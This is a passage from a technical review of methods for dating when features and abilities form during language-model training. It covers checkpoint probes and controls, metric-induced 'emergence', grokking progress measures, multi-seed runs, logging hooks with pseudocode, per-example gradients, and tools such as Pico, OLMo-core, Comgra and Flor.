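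These delays occur around when Pythia's readout reorganises, between steps 512 and 1,621. He and colleagues found that window by combining six measures of change and comparing the result with versions in which they shifted each measure in time independently. The real measures coincided more than the shifted ones in all three Pythia models (p = 0.005 in two and 0.04 in the largest), but not clearly in OLMo 2 (p = 0.12). A separate test used the readout rows to predict word categories, such as nouns for animals. In Pythia-160M, median accuracy across 35 categories rose from 50% at step 0 to 87% at the end of training, and 33 categories improved most between steps 128 and 1,000.

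To test whether how fast the readout learns affects the dates, the researchers trained three models of 31 million weights from the same starting weights, on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order. Only the readout's learning rate differed.

| Readout learning rate | Median step at which readout features peaked | Probe no longer ahead of the model's answers by | Loss at step 128, compared with the fastest readout | Final loss |
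|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter of normal | 128 | Step 2,048 | +2.08 | 3.41 |
| Normal | 64 | Step 1,024 | +1.20 | 3.38 |
| Four times normal | 32 | Step 1,024 | 0 | 3.37 |

A faster readout developed earlier and greatly lowered the early loss, but had little effect on the final loss. Someone comparing two training recipes at an early checkpoint could therefore credit better data for a difference that came from the readout. In a fourth run, halving the usual warmup did not change the peak step.

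This is causal evidence, but from one run per setting. The readout holds about 42% of the weights in these small models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so the readout's learning rate may matter less in larger models. The probe in this experiment predicted how common the next word was, which is much simpler than agreement. He and colleagues recommend reporting the model's own accuracy, a probe with its step-0 baseline, and a set of readout swaps for the same hidden states.

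### Jumps that depend on the metric

The way researchers score answers can make gradual improvement look like a jump. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they claimed that nonlinear or discontinuous metrics make the change look sudden, while linear or continuous metrics show smooth, predictable change. The same problem can arise when researchers compare checkpoints of a single model.

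Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the exact-match score rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. If a researcher dates the ability to when this score passes 50%, p must reach about 0.93 first, whereas it would only have to pass 0.5 if the answer were one token long.

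Multiple-choice accuracy has a similar effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a binary benchmark as measuring P(Z > τ), the probability that an underlying score Z exceeds a threshold τ. In the agreement task, Z is the margin between "are" and "is", and τ is zero. If the margins for different prompts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, moving their average from −0.2 to +0.2 raises accuracy from 2% to 98%. With a standard deviation of 1, the same shift raises it only from 42% to 58%. Accuracy on a set of nearly identical prompts can therefore jump sharply even when the margins change slightly and gradually.

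The obvious check is to plot the correct answer's probability or loss alongside accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, and removing any worked examples from them.

Some jumps in performance still appear when a different metric is used. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. They measured accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options, so lower is better. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. All three measures began to improve when the pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

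This is good evidence that thresholding isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't show what the models learned at that point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin et al., 2025) cites earlier work that links jumps on MMLU to learning the multiple-choice format. If a model already knew the answers but had not learned to reply with a letter, its scores on all three measures would jump once it learned to do so. Scoring the text of each option instead of its letter would help separate knowledge from format.

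Loss is also an unreliable way to compare the progress of different models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites evidence that two models with the same perplexity, a measure derived from loss, can still behave very differently on tasks when the kind of data changes.

Zhao and colleagues tested the metric argument on models that learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit ones. They trained hundreds of copies from different random seeds, and at many model sizes the results fell into a successful group and a failing group. The two groups remained when they replaced exact-match accuracy, which has a threshold, with the loss on the worst token in each answer, which changes continuously as the model does.

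*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, break at the same time. It also notes that Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some jumps might be real. A break in several measures at once is stronger evidence than a jump in one, but if all of them depend on the model's output, a change in the readout could move them together.

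Performance can also rise and fall repeatedly. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found behaviours that switched back and forth between checkpoints, even when scored as P(correct) − P(incorrect), while performance on ten common datasets stayed stable over the same training. For a behaviour like this, the first checkpoint above a threshold is a poor estimate of when it formed. To reduce the risk of misdating, He and colleagues required accuracy in their word-category test to stay above the threshold for three checkpoints in a row.

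### Abrupt changes that an average conceals

A smooth loss curve can also hide sudden learning. Suppose a model learns 100 unrelated skills, one every ten steps, and each skill is learned in a single step and lowers the loss by 1 nat on its own 1% of the examples. The average loss falls by 0.01 nats every ten steps, so the curve looks almost like a straight line.

Plotting the loss for each example would reveal these jumps, unless an example depends on several skills. POLCA, the method of Kangaslahti and colleagues, therefore also divides each example's loss change among directions in weight space. For their arithmetic model, they built a set of 50 directions by adding one every 200 steps, each time choosing the direction in which the loss curved most after excluding those already in the set. POLCA adds up each direction's share of the loss change over training, which gives each example a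 separate loss curve for every direction.

To date a jump in such a curve f, the researchers find the step t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

with Δ set to 100 steps in the arithmetic experiment. They call a jump hidden if it comes after the average loss has flattened, which happened at about step 1,000. By this definition, 36% of the groups that POLCA found had hidden jumps, compared with 2% when they divided the loss among individual weights. They found none when they grouped examples by ordinary loss curves. The hidden jumps, such as those for carrying a digit, therefore show up along particular weight directions and are much harder to see in an example's total loss.

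The dating formula has two weaknesses. It returns a step for any curve, even a gradual one, so a researcher should also report how large the change was. It also finds the start of a jump only when the quantity rises. For a falling loss, the expression as printed is largest where the drop levels off, so it gives the end of the jump instead.

In the Wikipedia model, 22 of the 26 directions the researchers kept had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. Along one direction, the loss for noun phrases that rename the noun before them moved in the opposite direction from the loss for similar phrases in lists. These changes would partly cancel out in an average over both kinds of phrase.

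### Measures built from the finished mechanism

Researchers can also uncover hidden progress by looking for the finished network's mechanism in earlier checkpoints. Nanda, Chan and colleagues did this in the study of grokking (delayed generalisation) mentioned earlier, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Their version had 113 numbers.

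They found that the finished network places each number on a circle. It represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It combines two inputs using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

together with the matching identity for the sine. The score for a possible answer c is then a weighted sum of terms cos(w(a + b − c)), one for each frequency. Every term reaches its maximum when c is the correct answer. The network relied on five frequencies.

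The researchers used those frequencies to build two progress measures:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the network's scores. It falls as the circular mechanism becomes able to do the task by itself.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed and everything else remains. It rises as the network comes to depend on the mechanism for examples it had memorised.

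For about the first 1,400 steps, the network memorised. The training loss and the excluded loss fell together, while the restricted loss stayed high. From then until about step 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses barely changed, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, because the mechanism was forming even though the network still failed on new examples. The test loss dropped sharply only between about steps 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost the weights it had used for memorisation. Using that drop to date the mechanism would therefore give a date thousands of steps too late.

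This evidence is retrospective, because the researchers chose the five frequencies by examining the finished network. Networks trained from other random seeds use other frequencies, so nobody could have monitored these exact quantities during a first run. The measures also track only the mechanism present at the end of training. If the network had briefly used another general method, the restricted loss would not have shown it.

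In a stronger test, researchers would use one training run to settle how to calculate the measure, then apply the same method to new runs, choosing the frequencies from the current checkpoint alone. They would then predict when the test loss will fall. This is much harder for a language model, because researchers rarely understand a mechanism well enough to write down a formula for it.

### Comparing several training runs

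The point at which a feature or ability forms in a single run may not be typical of the model or the training recipe. EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* adds 45 training runs to five original Pythia runs, giving ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Every run has the usual 154 checkpoints. A new seed changes both the starting weights and the contents of the batches, so a difference between two runs could come from either.

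Average performance was largely stable. Probe scores for seven language tasks, including parts of speech and sentiment, began to improve at around step 1,000, and most levelled off by about step 10,000. The scores followed very similar paths across model sizes, with an average correlation of 0.99. Individual answers varied more. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between runs of the same model size peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and settled at about 0.5. The researchers suspect that agreement peaked early because the models all chose the same wrong default answers.

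The researchers flagged a run as unusual if its final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for its model size. Only seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-weight model qualified, and both had spikes in their loss. They also used statistics of the weights to sort each run's checkpoints into five states. The two outliers left the usual sequence of states long before their accuracy fell, but this was of little use as an early warning because reliable predictions of final performance needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

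Even when average results are stable, the timing of a change can vary between runs. The 160-million-weight runs all made their first change of state at step 2,000. Excluding the two outliers, the 410-million-weight runs made theirs at step 18,000 on average, with a spread of 22,600 steps. The paper's text places the first three changes before step 10,000, but its table puts the second and third between steps 18,000 and 73,000. The accuracy curves are too coarse to settle the timing, because after step 3,000 the researchers tested only every 10,000 steps.

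For some abilities, the average across runs doesn't match any single run. Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion weights, reset each copy's last attention layer and readout to random values, and trained the copies further. When 10% of the new data came from the MMLU benchmark, one group of copies scored near 0% on it because they didn't answer in the right format, while the other group scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The copies' losses also formed two groups. Since the researchers had reset the readout, the experiment may partly show which copies relearned how to express an answer.

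A study with several seeds should report when the ability formed in each run and how many runs never developed it. Even with ten runs, a study has an 11% chance of missing an ability that forms in one run out of five.

### Controls from an untrained network

If a tool can find a feature before training starts, training may not have produced it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights. An automated system that labels features and scores the labels gave similar results for the random and trained networks. Much of this similarity may come from features for single tokens, such as "century", which need no training.

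As a control, the researcher should fit another autoencoder to the step-0 checkpoint, with the same dictionary size, penalty and text, and label its features in the same way. If 70% of features get a convincing label at step 1,000 and 60% do at step 0, training isn't needed to explain most of the step-1,000 result. The researcher should then check which of the step-1,000 features have a counterpart at step 0 that fires on the same tokens. This matters for the lasting features that Stecher and colleagues followed in Pythia-160M, since more than a third were already weakly active at step 0.

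Probes need the same control. In one of He and colleagues' tasks, the prompt describes two people in a shop and the model must name the one who receives a gift. A probe on Pythia-6.9B's final hidden states identified the recipient almost perfectly, but a probe on the untrained network was right 92% of the time. In a task that compares two numbers, the probe on the untrained network scored 86%, probably because it learned a value for each number from its token. High probe scores on these tasks are therefore poor evidence that the model had learned them. The agreement probes are more convincing because their accuracy started near chance.

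## Measuring a model while it trains

Saved checkpoints can date a change only to the interval between two of them, however carefully the date is checked. Pythia's readout reorganises during a period with only two public checkpoints, and better probes and controls cannot show what happened between them. Code that runs during training can take measurements at every step, but researchers must decide in advance what to measure.

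### The logging procedure

A researcher who wants to follow the plural signal through a training run would proceed like this:

1. Choose the site, such as the output of one layer or the final hidden state.
2. Attach a hook there to receive the site's output.
3. Choose the text. The hook can read the current training batch, which the model processes anyway, or a fixed set of texts, which takes an extra pass through the model.
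4. Reduce the activations to something small. In Pythia-1B, a single site produces 4.3 billion numbers for each batch of 2.1 million tokens, or about 8.6 gigabytes at two bytes per number.
5. Combine the results from all the processors that share the work.
6. Write the result to a file, along with the training step, the site and the text used.

The pseudocode below does this for the mean projection, the average of h · d. Here h is an activation and d is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1.

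```
d = plural_direction / length(plural_direction)
text_sets = {"plural": plural_prompts, "singular": singular_prompts}
recording = False

function hook(layer, input, output):
    if recording:
        h = detached output at the last token of each prompt
        total = total + sum of (h · d) over prompts
        count = count + number of prompts

attach hook to the chosen layer

for each training step s:
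    if s is a multiple of 10:
        recording = True
        for each name, prompts in text_sets:
            total = 0, count = 0
            run the model on this processor's share of prompts,
                with dropout and gradients off
            add up total and count across processors
            first processor writes (s, name, total / count)
        recording = False
    train on the next batch
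```

"Detached" means the hook takes the values without their link to the gradient calculation. Otherwise the software could keep the whole calculation in memory.

The code records plural and singular prompts separately because their projections can cancel when averaged together. For example, if the hidden states are (1, 0.8) for plural subjects and (1, −0.8) for singular ones, and d is (0, 1), the average projections are 0.8 and −0.8. The average over both groups is 0, and it stays 0 however strong the feature becomes.

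The processors share totals and counts because averaging their means can give the wrong result. If one processor has 100 prompts with a mean of 0.8 and another has 300 with a mean of 0.4, the correct mean is 0.5, but averaging the two means gives 0.6.

### Current batch or fixed texts

Each training batch contains different text, so a measurement can change even when the model hasn't. With the projections above, a batch in which 55% of the subjects are plural has a mean projection of 0.08, and a batch with 45% has a mean of −0.08. If the second batch follows the first, the logged mean drops by 0.16 only because the text changed.

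Averaging the readings from 100 steps makes random variation about ten times smaller, but it also blurs the timing of any real change. Averaging doesn't correct for a lasting shift in the data. If developers switch to a mixture with more computer code, every later reading will reflect the new mixture as well as the model.

A fixed set of texts avoids this problem, because any change in the reading must come from the model. The texts should be absent from the training data, or the model may memorise them. Fixed texts are especially useful in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own training text, so each batch changes as the model does. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, describes running a fixed "neutral" batch every 25 to 50 steps to see how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the starting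 model. Verma also advises comparing runs only at the same training step, because comparing their end points is unfair when one run was longer.

The main drawback of a fixed set is its small size. A feature that fires once per 100,000 tokens fires about 21 times in a batch of 2.1 million tokens, but only 0.5 times on average in a fixed set of 50,000. A randomly chosen set of that size has a 61% chance of containing no example of the feature. Since the set never changes, measurements would then miss the feature for the whole run.

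Even a count of 21 firings is noisy. If the firings are independent, the count typically varies by four or five from one batch to the next, so 16 in one batch and 26 in another could easily be chance. The firings also barely change the mean projection. If each adds 10 to a token's projection, 21 firings in 2.1 million tokens raise the mean by only 0.0001. For a rare feature, the hook should instead count the tokens above a threshold, or save the strongest few with their positions in the data so that someone can read them later.

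### The direction has to come first

The hook in the pseudocode needs a feature direction before training begins, but researchers usually find these directions by analysing a trained model. A direction from an earlier run with different random starting weights is unlikely to help, because the new network will generally represent the same property along a different direction.

Measuring a feature along its final direction can give a misleading history, even when that direction is correct. In the earlier example of a rotating feature, the plural signal lay along (0, 1) at step 1,000, (0.6, 0.8) at step 2,000 and (1, 0) at the end of training. If its strength was 1 throughout, a hook that used a fixed direction would record the values in the table.

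| Direction used by the hook | Step 1,000 | Step 2,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), from step 1,000 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| (1, 0), from the end of training | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

With the early direction, the feature seems to fade away. With the final one, it seems to form gradually. Neither happened.

Xu and colleagues and Stecher and colleagues both found that real features rotate during pretraining. Directions can also change after pretraining. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared probes fitted separately before and after GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. The probes' directions stayed similar in the early layers but differed much more in the middle and late ones. Label-free measurements of the raw hidden states showed the same pattern across layers, so the change extended beyond the property the probes were reading.

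One solution is to find the direction first, then repeat the training run with the hook in place. Several other methods give partial answers within a single run.

### Logging without a known direction

The simplest measurements are general statistics, such as the mean, variance and largest value of a layer's output. These need no prior knowledge of any feature, but they discard most of the information about direction. For example, the activations (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1) have the same mean, variance and largest value but point in very different directions.

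Some general statistics preserve a little more information. Verma measures whether activations on the fixed batch have moved outward or inward relative to the starting model, and reports that this tracked the model's capability better than the distance they moved. The evidence comes from one family of runs, and Verma doesn't claim a general law. Such a measure can show that a layer is changing, but a researcher still needs other methods to find out which features changed.

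The researcher can compute the mean projection on any direction d exactly after the run, because the average of h · d equals the dot product of the average h with d. The hook only has to save the average activation for each group of prompts, which in Pythia-1B takes 2,048 numbers per group, or about 8 kilobytes. The difference between the plural and singular averages also estimates the plural direction at each step, so the researcher can follow its rotation. This method works only for averages over groups chosen in advance. It cannot show how often a feature fires, because averaging discards the individual tokens.

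A probe refitted during training can also follow a rotating feature. The labels stay the same, and each new fit finds the best current direction. The log should include the probe's accuracy and the angle between its new direction and the last one. Some of that angle comes from chance, because two probes fitted to different samples of text will differ even if the model is the same. Fitting two probes to different samples at the same step measures this effect. Someone still has to think of the property and label examples of it before training.

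Random projections store a compressed version of each token's activation. The hook multiplies h by a fixed matrix P of random numbers, which might reduce 2,048 entries to k = 64. When the researcher later finds a direction d, (Ph) · (Pd) estimates h · d. If the random numbers are suitably scaled, the typical error is about ‖h‖/√k. For k = 64 that is an eighth of the activation's length, which is too coarse to detect a weak feature in one token. Raising k to 1,024 reduces the error to about 3%, but the compressed activations then take up half as much space as the originals. The matrix must stay the same throughout the run so that readings from different steps are comparable.

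### Dictionaries during training

A sparse autoencoder can record many features at once without labels, and the researcher can hold it fixed during the run if a suitable one already exists. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied this method to reinforcement learning, where training starts from a model that already has features. It compared the set of active features with the original model's, dividing the number of features the two sets share by the number that appear in at least one of them. This overlap fell smoothly from 1 to 0.716. The paper describes this as about 28% turnover, but if the two sets are the same size, each still shares about 83% of its features with the other.

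The autoencoder's reconstruction error rose only slightly, from 52.1% to 53.9% of the variance in the activations, so the researchers argue that the shift in features didn't come from a deteriorating dictionary. This is reasonable, but the autoencoder missed more than half of the variance from the start, and it can't show new features that form there. A fixed dictionary would also be a poor choice for pretraining, since He and colleagues found that one fitted to the final readout failed on early checkpoints.

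The alternative is to train the dictionary alongside the model. SAE-Track could work this way, but Xu and colleagues tested it on saved checkpoints, so their experiments don't show how well it would keep up with a model that is still training. A dictionary that lags behind the model could record a feature some time after it formed, and SAE-Track's copied weights could create the false continuity described earlier.

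The dictionary also must not affect the language model's training, so it should be trained on detached activations, which keep its gradients from reaching the model. *FactorEngram* (2026) trains a sparse dictionary and a language model together, but it uses the dictionary as a memory component of the model. Its training loss adds a penalty for using many dictionary entries to the usual loss for predicting the next token. Because this penalty affects what the model learns, the dictionary cannot serve as an independent record of that learning.

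| What the run records | What the researcher chooses beforehand | What the record can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, variance and largest value | The site | Rotations and most individual features |
| Mean activation for each group of texts | The site and the groups | How often a feature fires |
| Accuracy and direction of a refitted probe | The site and a labelled property | Properties that nobody labelled |
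| Random projections | The site, the tokens and the compressed size | Weak features |
| Features from a dictionary | The site, the dictionary's size and its penalty | Features the dictionary hasn't learned |

### Finding which texts push a feature

Activations show what the model represents at each step, while gradients show how the training text is changing it. A batch gradient adds together the effects of many texts, so a researcher who wants to know which texts helped the model learn plural agreement, for example, needs a separate gradient for each one.

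A layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W has a convenient shortcut. Let a_t be the layer's input at token t, and let g_t be the gradient of the text's loss L with respect to the layer's output there. The gradient for the weights is

∂L/∂W = Σ_t g_t ⊗ a_t,

where ⊗ multiplies every entry of g_t by every entry of a_t.

The first update in the keys example shows how this works. The input to the readout was (1, 0.2), and the model gave "are" a probability of 0.38 and "is" a probability of 0.62. The gradient for each score is the word's probability, minus 1 if the word is correct, so g is (−0.62, 0.62). Multiplying the two lists gives

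| Readout row | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| "are" | −0.62 × 1 = −0.62 | −0.62 × 0.2 = −0.124 |
| "is" | 0.62 × 1 = 0.62 | 0.62 × 0.2 = 0.124 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, training adds 0.062 and 0.012 to the "are" row and subtracts the same amounts from the "is" row, as before.

Training software already computes both lists but normally combines the products for the whole batch at once, which loses each text's contribution. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that uses one hook to record *a* as the model processes the text and another to record *g* as the gradients pass back through it. Researchers can wrap the library around an existing training program, such as OLMo's, without rewriting the training loop.

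Storing the two lists can take less space than storing their product. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, the full gradient has about 4.2 million entries. The lists have 4,096 entries per token, so they take less space only for texts shorter than 1,024 tokens. The library can also compress each list to 64 entries with a random projection. The gradient for a text of any length then fits in a 64-by-64 matrix. As with activations, the projections must stay the same across steps and processors.

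These are still gradients, which an optimizer such as Adam turns into different updates. Estimating how one text would change the update requires Adam's averages from that step, so the library does the calculation during training. It cannot apply Adam's formula after a random projection, because Adam scales each weight's gradient separately and the projection mixes the gradients together. Liu and colleagues instead keep a random selection of individual gradient entries, so the formula can still be applied to each one.

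To test whether gradient records identify influential texts, researchers trained GPT-2 on 512 short sequences, then repeated the training 50 times, leaving out a different sequence each time. With full gradients, estimates that took Adam into account had an average rank correlation of 0.845 with the real changes in loss, which is strong agreement. With random selections of gradient entries, larger selections gave better estimates. However, each run lasted only 16 steps, and influence may be much harder to estimate over a full pretraining run. The test also measured changes in loss, which may not correspond to any particular feature.

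### The 2023 attempt to record every gradient

A 2023 post, *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability*, describes an attempt to record the gradients of small language models at every training step and use them to explain the models. The main example is a three-layer model with 12.2 million weights, trained five times over on a small collection of Wikipedia articles. The record took up 882 gigabytes.

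The researchers did not record the input table or the readout because they were too large. With a vocabulary of 28,000 words and 200 entries per word, these two matrices hold about nine-tenths of the model's weights. A record without them could not show how the rows for "are" and "is" changed.

At first the researchers recorded one gradient per batch of 20 texts, but they found no relationship between the weight changes and the text in the batch. They then calculated a separate gradient for each text. For each weight, they collected the texts that had caused unusually large changes and looked for words that were more common in those texts than in the training data as a whole. Several ways of ranking these words produced only very common or very rare words, so they settled on a rule with thresholds adjusted to the data.

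The gradient method picked out 46 neurons and linked 23 of them to particular words. One neuron's weights changed sharply when the training text contained "war", though the neuron hadn't stood out in an analysis of activations. To check the link, the researchers switched the neuron off and examined the 232 cases where the model predicted "war" with the neuron either on or off. The prediction changed in 56% of them, typically to "war", which suggests that the neuron had been suppressing that prediction. Switching it off also changed 57% of the predictions involving "film", a link the method had missed, so the neuron affected more than predictions of "war".

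The switching-off test is useful because it doesn't depend on the rule for choosing words. But nearly all the successes were in the last layer. In the first layer, the gradients had identified only about 2% of the words whose predictions changed, and the researchers found no way to interpret the changes in the attention heads.

The method also looked for large changes in individual weights, which makes it unlikely to find a feature spread across many neurons. Suppose a feature's direction has equal entries for 200 neurons, and an update moves the layer's output by a distance of 1 along it. Each neuron moves by only 1/√200, or about 0.07. If unrelated changes move each neuron by about 0.1, no single neuron stands out. Someone who knew the direction could add up the small movements along it and recover the full distance of 1, with noise of only about 0.1. The post calls this a "chicken-and-egg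 problem". A researcher who records every gradient therefore still needs to know the direction, as with the hook in the pseudocode, but can supply it after the gradients are recorded.

### Pico, OLMo-core and Comgra

Existing logging tools make different choices about what to record and how often.

Pico, a toolkit by Diehl Martinez, Africa and colleagues (2025) for training and studying small language models, saves full activations and gradients during training. By default, it saves them every 1,000 steps from the value and output matrices of each attention layer and the last matrix of each feed-forward layer. The data come from the current training batch and, optionally, a fixed evaluation batch. Pico also saves the training batch, so researchers can see which text produced the measurements.

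For most of training, Pico's default setting takes readings no more often than Pythia's developers saved checkpoints. It records more kinds of data, but leaves the same gaps between readings. Recording these activations and gradients during training mainly saves work, because Pico also saves the weights, and a researcher could use those to recompute them afterwards, including at sites that Pico hadn't recorded.

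In one of Pico's case studies, researchers alternated ordinary training with short bursts of learning on small tasks. Effective rank, which measures how many independent directions a matrix uses, fell sharply in both the weights and the gradients whenever the loss spiked. The researchers suggest that the bursts temporarily compress the model. The correlation doesn't establish this, and readings 1,000 steps apart couldn't show which change came first if both happened between readings.

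OLMo-core's monitor records much less about each site, but it covers nearly all sites and, by default, records at every step. According to *Source code for olmo_core.train.callbacks.gap_monitor*, the monitor attaches hooks to every component of the model and logs the mean, variance and largest absolute value of each activation and its gradient. Just before each update, it logs the same statistics for the weights and their gradients.

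For activations, the monitor calculates the variance within each text and averages the results. A comment in the code describes this method as taking less computation and "probably good enough", but it can hide differences between texts. If every activation entry is +1 in one text and −1 in another, the logged variance is 0, while the variance over both texts together is 1. The monitor works well for detecting instability, but a feature could form without noticeably affecting these statistics.

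The same code can also save raw gradients, though this is off by default. Developers can limit saving to a range of steps, such as those between Pythia's checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000, and to the first n entries along each dimension of a matrix. With n = 100, a 2,048-by-2,048 gradient shrinks to 10,000 numbers. But these entries all come from one corner of the matrix, so for a readout they cover only the first 100 tokens in the vocabulary, which may not include "are" or "is".

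Comgra (Dietz, Fellenz and colleagues, 2024) is a debugging tool for neural networks that lets researchers vary how often it records. Dietz and colleagues recommend recording often at the start of training and less often later. Researchers can also sort inputs into types and set a recording rate for each, such as every batch that contains a rare word and one in a thousand of the others. This helps with rare features if the researcher can guess which inputs will activate them.

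The 2024 version of Comgra had to decide before processing a batch whether to record that step, so it couldn't use an unusually high loss as a reason to record it. Dietz and colleagues were working on a version that would decide afterwards.

| Tool | What it records | How often | Which text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pico | Full activations and gradients at chosen sites | Every 1,000 steps by default | Current batch, or a fixed one as well |
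| OLMo-core's monitor | Summary statistics for nearly every activation, weight matrix and gradient | Every step by default | Current batch |
| Comgra | Chosen activations and gradients, as statistics and individual examples | Variable, with a separate rate for each type of input | Inputs of the recorded steps |
| dattri-LLM | Gradients for individual texts at chosen layers | Every step, or less often | Current batch |

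Dietz and colleagues warn that anyone who forgets to record something may have to repeat the whole training run. For example, a log of only the final hidden state can't show that a signal for plurals first formed in the third layer. Researchers who take measurements during training should also save checkpoints and sample outputs, which can help answer questions they think of later.

### When measurement changes the run

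Logging code can change the training it is supposed to observe. In PyTorch, the software that all these tools use, any value that a forward hook returns replaces the layer's output, so returning a rounded copy of the activations would result in a slightly different model. An extra pass over a fixed batch can also use up random numbers, which changes the units that dropout switches off in the next training step. The logging code can avoid this by turning dropout off during the extra pass, or by saving the random-number state before the pass and restoring it afterwards.

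Readings from passes outside training can also contaminate the log. Some programs run a trial batch before training to check that everything works, and OLMo-core's monitor discards the readings from it. Liu and colleagues' library can set aside its records for the current step while the model processes a validation batch, then resume with those records unchanged.

Hooks can also interfere with compilation, which speeds up a model by combining many small operations into larger ones. OLMo-core's monitor excludes its hook functions from compilation, which can force the compiler to split the model into smaller pieces. According to *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026), hooks written in Python make the graphics processor wait for the main processor and force the software onto slower execution paths. The paper's tool avoids the wait by building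 the recording step into the model's operations. The paper's findings concern models generating text, but training programs that use similar hooks and compilers may slow down for the same reasons.

Splitting operations differently can change the results slightly, because computers round after each calculation. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. Over thousands of training steps, such differences can grow until models trained with and without hooks have noticeably different weights. The run with hooks is still valid, but a feature may form at a different step than it would have without them.

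Some hooks change training on purpose. Liu and colleagues used theirs to drop the less useful half of each batch while fine-tuning a model to summarise conversations. The model's perplexity on the test data fell from 6.31 to 5.11. A researcher who reuses such code to observe a run needs to switch off the part that changes training.

The simplest way to check whether hooks alter training is to start two copies from the same full checkpoint, train both on the same 100 batches with hooks in only one, and compare the weights. If the weights differ, the hooks may not be the cause, because some GPU operations give slightly different results each time. Repeating the test with no hooks in either copy shows whether the weights differ even without them.

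## Re-running part of training to measure again or test a cause

Researchers can re-run part of training to take measurements missing from the original log. For example, to study how Pythia's readout reorganises, they could re-run steps 512 to 2,000 and measure the readout at every step, which would repeat about 1% of the original training. They can also change one thing during the repeated steps to test what causes a feature to form.

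### Adding log statements after the run

Garcia, Liu and colleagues call this practice hindsight logging in *Hindsight Logging for Model Training* (2021). Developers log only basic quantities such as the loss, save checkpoints, and add other log statements later, when they have a question. Their software, Flor, automatically saves the checkpoints and handles the replay for PyTorch programs.

Saving a checkpoint means copying data out of the graphics processor, converting it to a file format and writing it to disk. Flor makes the copy, then a separate process does the slower conversion and writing while training continues. For runs in which checkpoints were the main source of overhead, this reduced the average overhead from 4.76% of training time to 1.74%. Logging everything in advance adds much more time. For one small image network, recording histograms of the activations, weights and gradients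 four times per epoch (one pass through the training data) added 180% to the training time, or 26% with background writing.

Flor decides after each epoch whether to save. If a checkpoint takes M seconds to write and an epoch takes C seconds to compute, it saves when

M/C < ε · n/(k + 1),

where n is the number of epochs so far, k is the number of checkpoints so far and ε is the overhead the developer will accept, which was 6.67% in the tests. (A further condition ensures that replay is worthwhile, but it made no difference at this setting.) If M is 12 and C is 50, Flor saves after epochs 4, 8 and 11. By then it has spent 36 seconds on saving and 550 on training, an overhead of 6.5%. This rule controls cost and takes no account of when features form.

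The time a replay takes depends on where the new log statement goes. If it comes after an epoch's training steps, Flor can load the saved result of those steps and skip them. In the eight tasks that Garcia and colleagues tested, this was 7 to 1,123 times as fast as training again. This kind of replay amounts to checkpoint analysis, since Flor only reads saved states. To log gradients within an epoch, Flor has to repeat the training steps.

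Several processors can share that work, because each can start from a different checkpoint. In the tests, the speed-up was close to the number of processors, and it fell short mainly because the epochs could not be split evenly. With 200 epochs and 16 processors, some processors must handle 13 epochs, so the replay can be at most 200/13, or about 15.4, times as fast.

*Multiversion Hindsight Logging for Continuous Training* (Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2023) extended Flor to cover many past versions of a program. Suppose a team has trained 20 versions of a model and now wants to know how well each represents plural subjects. Someone adds a probe for this to the newest program, and the extended system, FlorDB, finds the matching place in the older ones, inserts the probe and re-runs what is needed. Before re-running anything, it estimates how long this will take from the timings of the original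 runs, with an error of at most 5%. *Flow with FlorDB* (Garcia, Chasins and colleagues, 2024) extends the system to whole pipelines, including the programs that prepare the data.

When storage is limited, FlorDB can keep as few as two checkpoints per run, one from the middle and one from the end. Two processors can then replay the run in half the original time. This is less useful for studying a short stretch of training. If the only full checkpoints are at steps 71,500 and 143,000, measuring steps 70,000 to 71,000 would mean replaying from step 0.

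### What an exact replay needs

Besides the weights, Adam's averages, the random-number state and the data position, a researcher who wants to repeat the original updates exactly needs:

- Adam's step count and the position in the learning-rate schedule
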